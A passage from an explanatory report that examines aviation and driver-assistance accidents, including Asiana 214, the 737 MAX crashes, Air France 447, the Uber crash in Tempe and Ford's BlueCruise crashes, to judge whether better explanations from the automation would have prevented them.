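The accuracy figures are also weak evidence about real diversions. The data came from a survey in which 46 people ranked airports in 12 scenarios. The researchers generated 7,140 cases from these and used a formula to label each by its similarity to the original scenarios. A choice counts as "correct" if it matches the formula's label, rather than the judgement of a pilot who considered that case. Because the formula relied on distances between cases, it may have favoured rules that cover rounded regions. None of the seven factors concerned a sick passenger, so the software, like NASA's planner, can't take one into account. No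 pilots have used the system yet, but the researchers plan to test it with pilots and with real flight data.

Readable rules are more practical for airports than for driving. Seven numbers describe an airport, whereas a camera image has millions of pixels, and no one could read a rule about those. Engineers could let a neural network detect pedestrians and then use readable rules to decide when to brake. An explanation such as "pedestrian detected, so brake" would then be faithful to the decision, but it would not explain why the network detected a pedestrian. Models such as Alpamayo-R1 give up this division to learn every step from camera images to the car's path together.

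## Was an explanation what was missing in accidents?

In the best-known accidents involving automation, the systems gave operators hardly any reasons. Investigators reconstructed what each system did, what the operators could see and how they responded, and then recommended changes. We can use their findings to ask whether a better explanation would have helped, or whether the operators lacked something else, such as attention or time.

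The automation in the four aircraft accidents below followed rules that engineers had written and used no machine learning, so explaining a neural network would probably be harder than these accidents suggest. The cars were closer to current AI, because software that recognizes vehicles and pedestrians generally relies on machine learning.

### Asiana 214: the wrong idea of a mode

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had only 33 hours on the 777, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, and the pilot beside him had just qualified as an instructor.

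The 777's autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to keep the speed that the pilot has chosen. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out in its slides, *Operational Factors*, how the pilot lost this protection without meaning to:

1. He selected a mode called "flight level change", and the aircraft began to climb.
2. To stop the climb, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
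3. The autothrottle switched to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them.

From then on, the autothrottle would not add power if the aircraft became too slow. The pilot told investigators he thought it was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*.

In *mode confusion*, a crew believes the automation is in one state when it is in another. Unlike pilots who ask "What is it doing now?", the crew doesn't realize that it has misunderstood the automation, so it has no reason to ask.

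The 777 displays the autothrottle's mode at the top of each pilot's main screen. The pilots could read the word HOLD there, but a pilot also has to know what the autothrottle is holding. In its final report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the NTSB found that the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. The instructor was probably busy with the flaps and did not notice the first mode change, which the pilot had not called out.

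The NTSB listed the complexity of these systems among the contributing causes, along with Boeing's inadequate description of them, Asiana's training and the crew's fatigue. It wanted a simpler design as well as better training. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed even in HOLD. KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem.

Other pilots had made the same mistake. One Asiana instructor knew of at least three, and other airlines told an NTSB board member that crews did not understand HOLD well. An NTSB investigator replied that Boeing had used the same logic on its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s. That record could mean that pilots usually cope with the design, or that many have been confused by it but noticed their falling speed in time.

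A label such as "HOLD: speed not controlled" might have corrected the pilot's belief. The display gave only the mode's name, and this label would have added its consequence, which belongs to level 3 of Chen's scheme. But the crew also failed to monitor the airspeed, which was on the same screen, so they might not have read a longer label either. A spoken warning would have had a better chance of working if it had come early enough and said that the speed was falling and the autothrottle would not correct it.

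### The 737 MAX: a function that pilots had not heard of

Asiana's pilot misunderstood a mode that he had studied, but the crew of Lion Air flight 610 could not have studied the function that repeatedly pushed their plane's nose down, because Boeing had left it out of the manual.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the 737 MAX's tail surface to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep. On 29 October 2018, a fault in the one sensor MCAS relied on made this angle look too steep, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

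Indonesia's investigators found the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. They also found that neither the flight manual nor the training had covered it, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The Independent quotes them as writing that this absence made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure. Their nine contributing factors also included failures by the airline and its maintenance contractors.

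Their recommendations also covered the cockpit display. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that they wanted Boeing to activate an alert that shows when the two angle sensors disagree. The alert would have given the crew a clue to the cause, but it would not have named the function that was moving the tail. They also asked Boeing to consider how alerts affect a crew, since a single bad sensor can set off several at once.

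The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before and landed safely. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, helped the crew resolve the problem. He had not read about MCAS either, so pilots could evidently stop it without knowing what it was. It probably helped that he did not have to fly the aircraft while he was thinking.

The crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suggests that knowing about MCAS might not have been enough to save the Lion Air flight. By the time flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and American regulators had required the flight manual to include the procedure for stopping it. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew cut the power to the tail's electric motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the tail by hand. At the speed the aircraft was flying, the force of the air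 on the tail makes the hand wheel very hard to turn. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The Ethiopian investigators' final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that it gave too little attention to how the crew managed the aircraft's speed and the emergency. In both accounts, the crew identified the right switches but still lost control.

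The same fault occurred in both accidents, and information about the function was available only in the second. The accidents differ in too many other ways to measure the value of that information, but the second crash shows that it was not enough to prevent an accident. Boeing's remedy was mostly to change the function. The company announced that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could overcome with the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training.

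### Air France 447: a missing connection

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. According to *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigation bureau, the measured speeds became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

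The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but never connected the loss of airspeed information with it. A message such as "Autopilot off: airspeed unreliable", available in the first seconds, would have given them the reason the autopilot disconnected and pointed them to that procedure in the manual.

Once the aircraft was stalling, the crew had to make sense of several misleading signals:

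- The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The A330 did not directly display its angle to the oncoming air, which would have confirmed the stall.
- The aircraft shook, as the A330 does near a stall. Flying reports that the pilots' training had probably led them to associate shaking with excessive speed.
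- The stall warning fell silent when the measured speed was below 60 knots. If the pilots lowered the nose and the speed rose, the warning could return, as though the correct action had been a mistake.
- The *flight director*, a pair of bars that show a pilot how to steer, disengaged and re-engaged. The pilot may have followed its commands to raise the nose, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012).

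According to Aviation Safety, the BEA recommended that the aircraft indicate to pilots when the flight director disengages and re-engages, and that regulators review how the stall warning behaves at very low speeds. Both changes concern the state of a system and would not require the automation to justify anything. The bureau also wanted pilots to practise flying by hand at high altitude and dealing with surprise.

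The BEA had good reason to include training. It wrote that an unexpected event can cause a "momentary but profound loss of comprehension", and that a crew that cannot first control the aircraft may never diagnose the problem (quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012)). A written explanation would have been most likely to help right after the autopilot disconnected, but pilots who did not respond to 54 seconds of stall warning seem very unlikely to have read one.

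### Tempe: a car that kept changing its mind about a pedestrian

All the pilots in these accidents were trying to control their aircraft, while in most of the car crashes the driver was doing something else.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died.

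The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software had classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, the software restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and left emergencies to the operator. The emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car was off.

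The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. According to the timings in *Blind Spot*, the car alerted her about 0.2 seconds before the impact and travelled about three and a half metres in that time.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It also found that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor. The operator was watching a phone, so a dashboard display explaining the software's classifications would not have helped.

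An earlier alert might have given the operator time to stop. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car covers about 80 metres in four seconds. If she had heard an alert four seconds before the collision and taken two and a half seconds to look up and brake, the car would have travelled 50 metres before braking and another 29 while stopping hard, leaving about a metre to spare. However, a test vehicle that sounded an alert whenever it could not confidently classify an object might have done so all day, and operators would have learned to ignore it. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this "cry wolf" effect.

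After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months before the crash, the company had reduced the staff in each car from two to one. A second person could have watched the road too, and might have discouraged the first from watching television.

### Mountain View and the wider Autopilot investigation

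Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's level 2 system, steered left out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California. It hit a concrete barrier at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), The Almanac reports, and the driver died. He had been playing a game on his phone. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so he already knew about the fault and where it occurred, and an explanation could not have given him a more specific warning.

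The NTSB's chairman also said the driver would probably have survived if the crash cushion in front of the barrier had been working.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, looked at Autopilot crashes in bulk. When it closed its main investigation in April 2024, it sorted 467 of them into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | What the driver probably lacked |
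|---|---|---|
| Car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 | Attention |
| Car left a slippery road | 145 | Grip, or awareness of the conditions |
| Driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering, and the car left the road | 111 | Awareness of the system's current state |

The last column is an interpretation of NHTSA's categories. The 111 crashes in the bottom row resemble Asiana 214, because a driver who nudges the wheel and does not realize that the car has stopped steering is also relying on a function that is no longer working. A clearer signal that the steering had switched off might have prevented some of these crashes, even if it gave no reason.

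NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how much the system allowed drivers to do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

### BlueCruise: a limit that was not in the manual

Ford's BlueCruise is a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways and monitors their eyes with a camera. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, completed on 31 March 2026, covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night. In both crashes, neither the car nor the driver braked.

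In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. His car was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Honda had been in his line of sight for about 12 seconds.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). At long range, sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and unnecessary braking is also dangerous. The separate emergency braking system could in principle act at higher speeds, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current sensors to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence in such conditions. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph rule.

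This is the clearest example of a missing explanation in the car cases. A driver who doesn't know the rule could reasonably believe that a car that slows smoothly for moving traffic will also slow for a stopped car. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor, inferring that the driver was familiar with it from the more than 11,000 miles he had driven the car and from what he told Ford afterwards. But he could have been familiar with everyday use of BlueCruise and still not have known about a limit that Ford had not described to him.

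The car warned the driver to watch the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead three times, for a total of one second. The monitoring system classed him as attentive because even a glance of 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer.

Those warnings told him what to do but not why it mattered just then. A warning such as "Watch the road: car may not brake for stopped vehicles" would have given him a reason, and he might have looked up for longer. Or he might have glanced up, as he did, and gone back to the map. The NTSB considers warnings a weak remedy and does not think drivers can be expected to weigh such limits when choosing their speed.

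An explanation would have had almost no chance of preventing the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people. The driver was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at nearly twice the legal limit or more. She was probably looking at a phone she held at the top of the steering wheel, which the monitoring camera could not distinguish from looking at the road. The car requested a collision warning at most 0.2 seconds before the impact.

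The NTSB wrote that unfamiliarity had played no part in this crash either, or in any of its earlier level 2 cases. But it could not interview the Philadelphia driver, and it states elsewhere in the report that it could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. Some drivers evidently do misunderstand what their cars can do. In a survey the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating a level 2 car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

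For Ford, the NTSB recommended monitoring that adds up short glances and detects phones, emergency braking that drivers can't switch off while using BlueCruise, and tighter limits on speeding. More generally, it favours designs that keep drivers involved, and describes steering systems that share control with the driver and keep to the centre of the lane less precisely. Drivers can feel that such a system is imperfect, so they rely on it less. This makes the system's limits transparent without a display, even to drivers who are looking elsewhere.

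### What was missing in each case

The accidents can be grouped by what the operators lacked. The last column is a judgement, in which better manuals and mode labels count as explanations.

| Accident | What the operators mainly lacked | Could a better explanation have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Knowledge that the function existed | Quite likely |
| Asiana 214 | Understanding of the system's current state | Quite likely, if it had drawn attention to the speed |
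| Air France 447 | A reason for the disconnection, and clear information about the system's state | Possibly, in the first seconds |
| Ethiopian 302 | Time, and a workable way to regain control | Unlikely |
| San Antonio | Attention, and knowledge of a limit | Possibly, before the trip |
| Tempe | Attention, then time | Unlikely, though an earlier alert might have |
| Mountain View | Attention | Very unlikely |
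| Philadelphia | Attention and sobriety | Very unlikely |

The Air France accident is the only one in which explaining a particular action as the automation took it would have helped much. The Lion Air crew needed to learn about MCAS before flying, and the Asiana crew needed to know what a mode would do next. But most experiments on explanations test reasons for individual recommendations.

The car crashes also show a limit on what any system can explain. In San Antonio, the car did not slow down, so there was no action to explain. It could have displayed a standing warning about stopped vehicles, but it could not have alerted the driver to a Honda it had not recognized as a hazard.

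### The accidents that did not happen

Investigators study failures, so they usually don't see the cases where an explanation worked. Suppose pilots make 1,000 mode errors, a clear display lets them correct 990, and the other ten end in accidents. Investigators will write ten reports about crews who had a clear display and missed it. Anyone who read only those reports would conclude that the display was useless.

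Investigators rarely examine how a crew coped with a problem. They examined how a Lion Air crew had coped with MCAS only because the next day's crew could not, and the aircraft crashed. Pilots can report their own mistakes through confidential schemes, which record some of the errors that people caught in time, but nobody knows what share.

Investigators often can't determine what the operator was shown before a crash. Air France 447's recorder did not store the flight director's commands, so the BEA had to reconstruct them. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the car's sensors detected saved no data from the crash, and in Philadelphia the NTSB could not tell whether the last-moment warning appeared. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require cars with level 2 systems to record such alerts. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, no rule requires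 manufacturers to record how these systems operate.

Near misses in cars are even harder to find. If a dashboard message makes a driver look up in time, there is no crash to report. American manufacturers have to report serious crashes involving level 2 systems, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an online forum.
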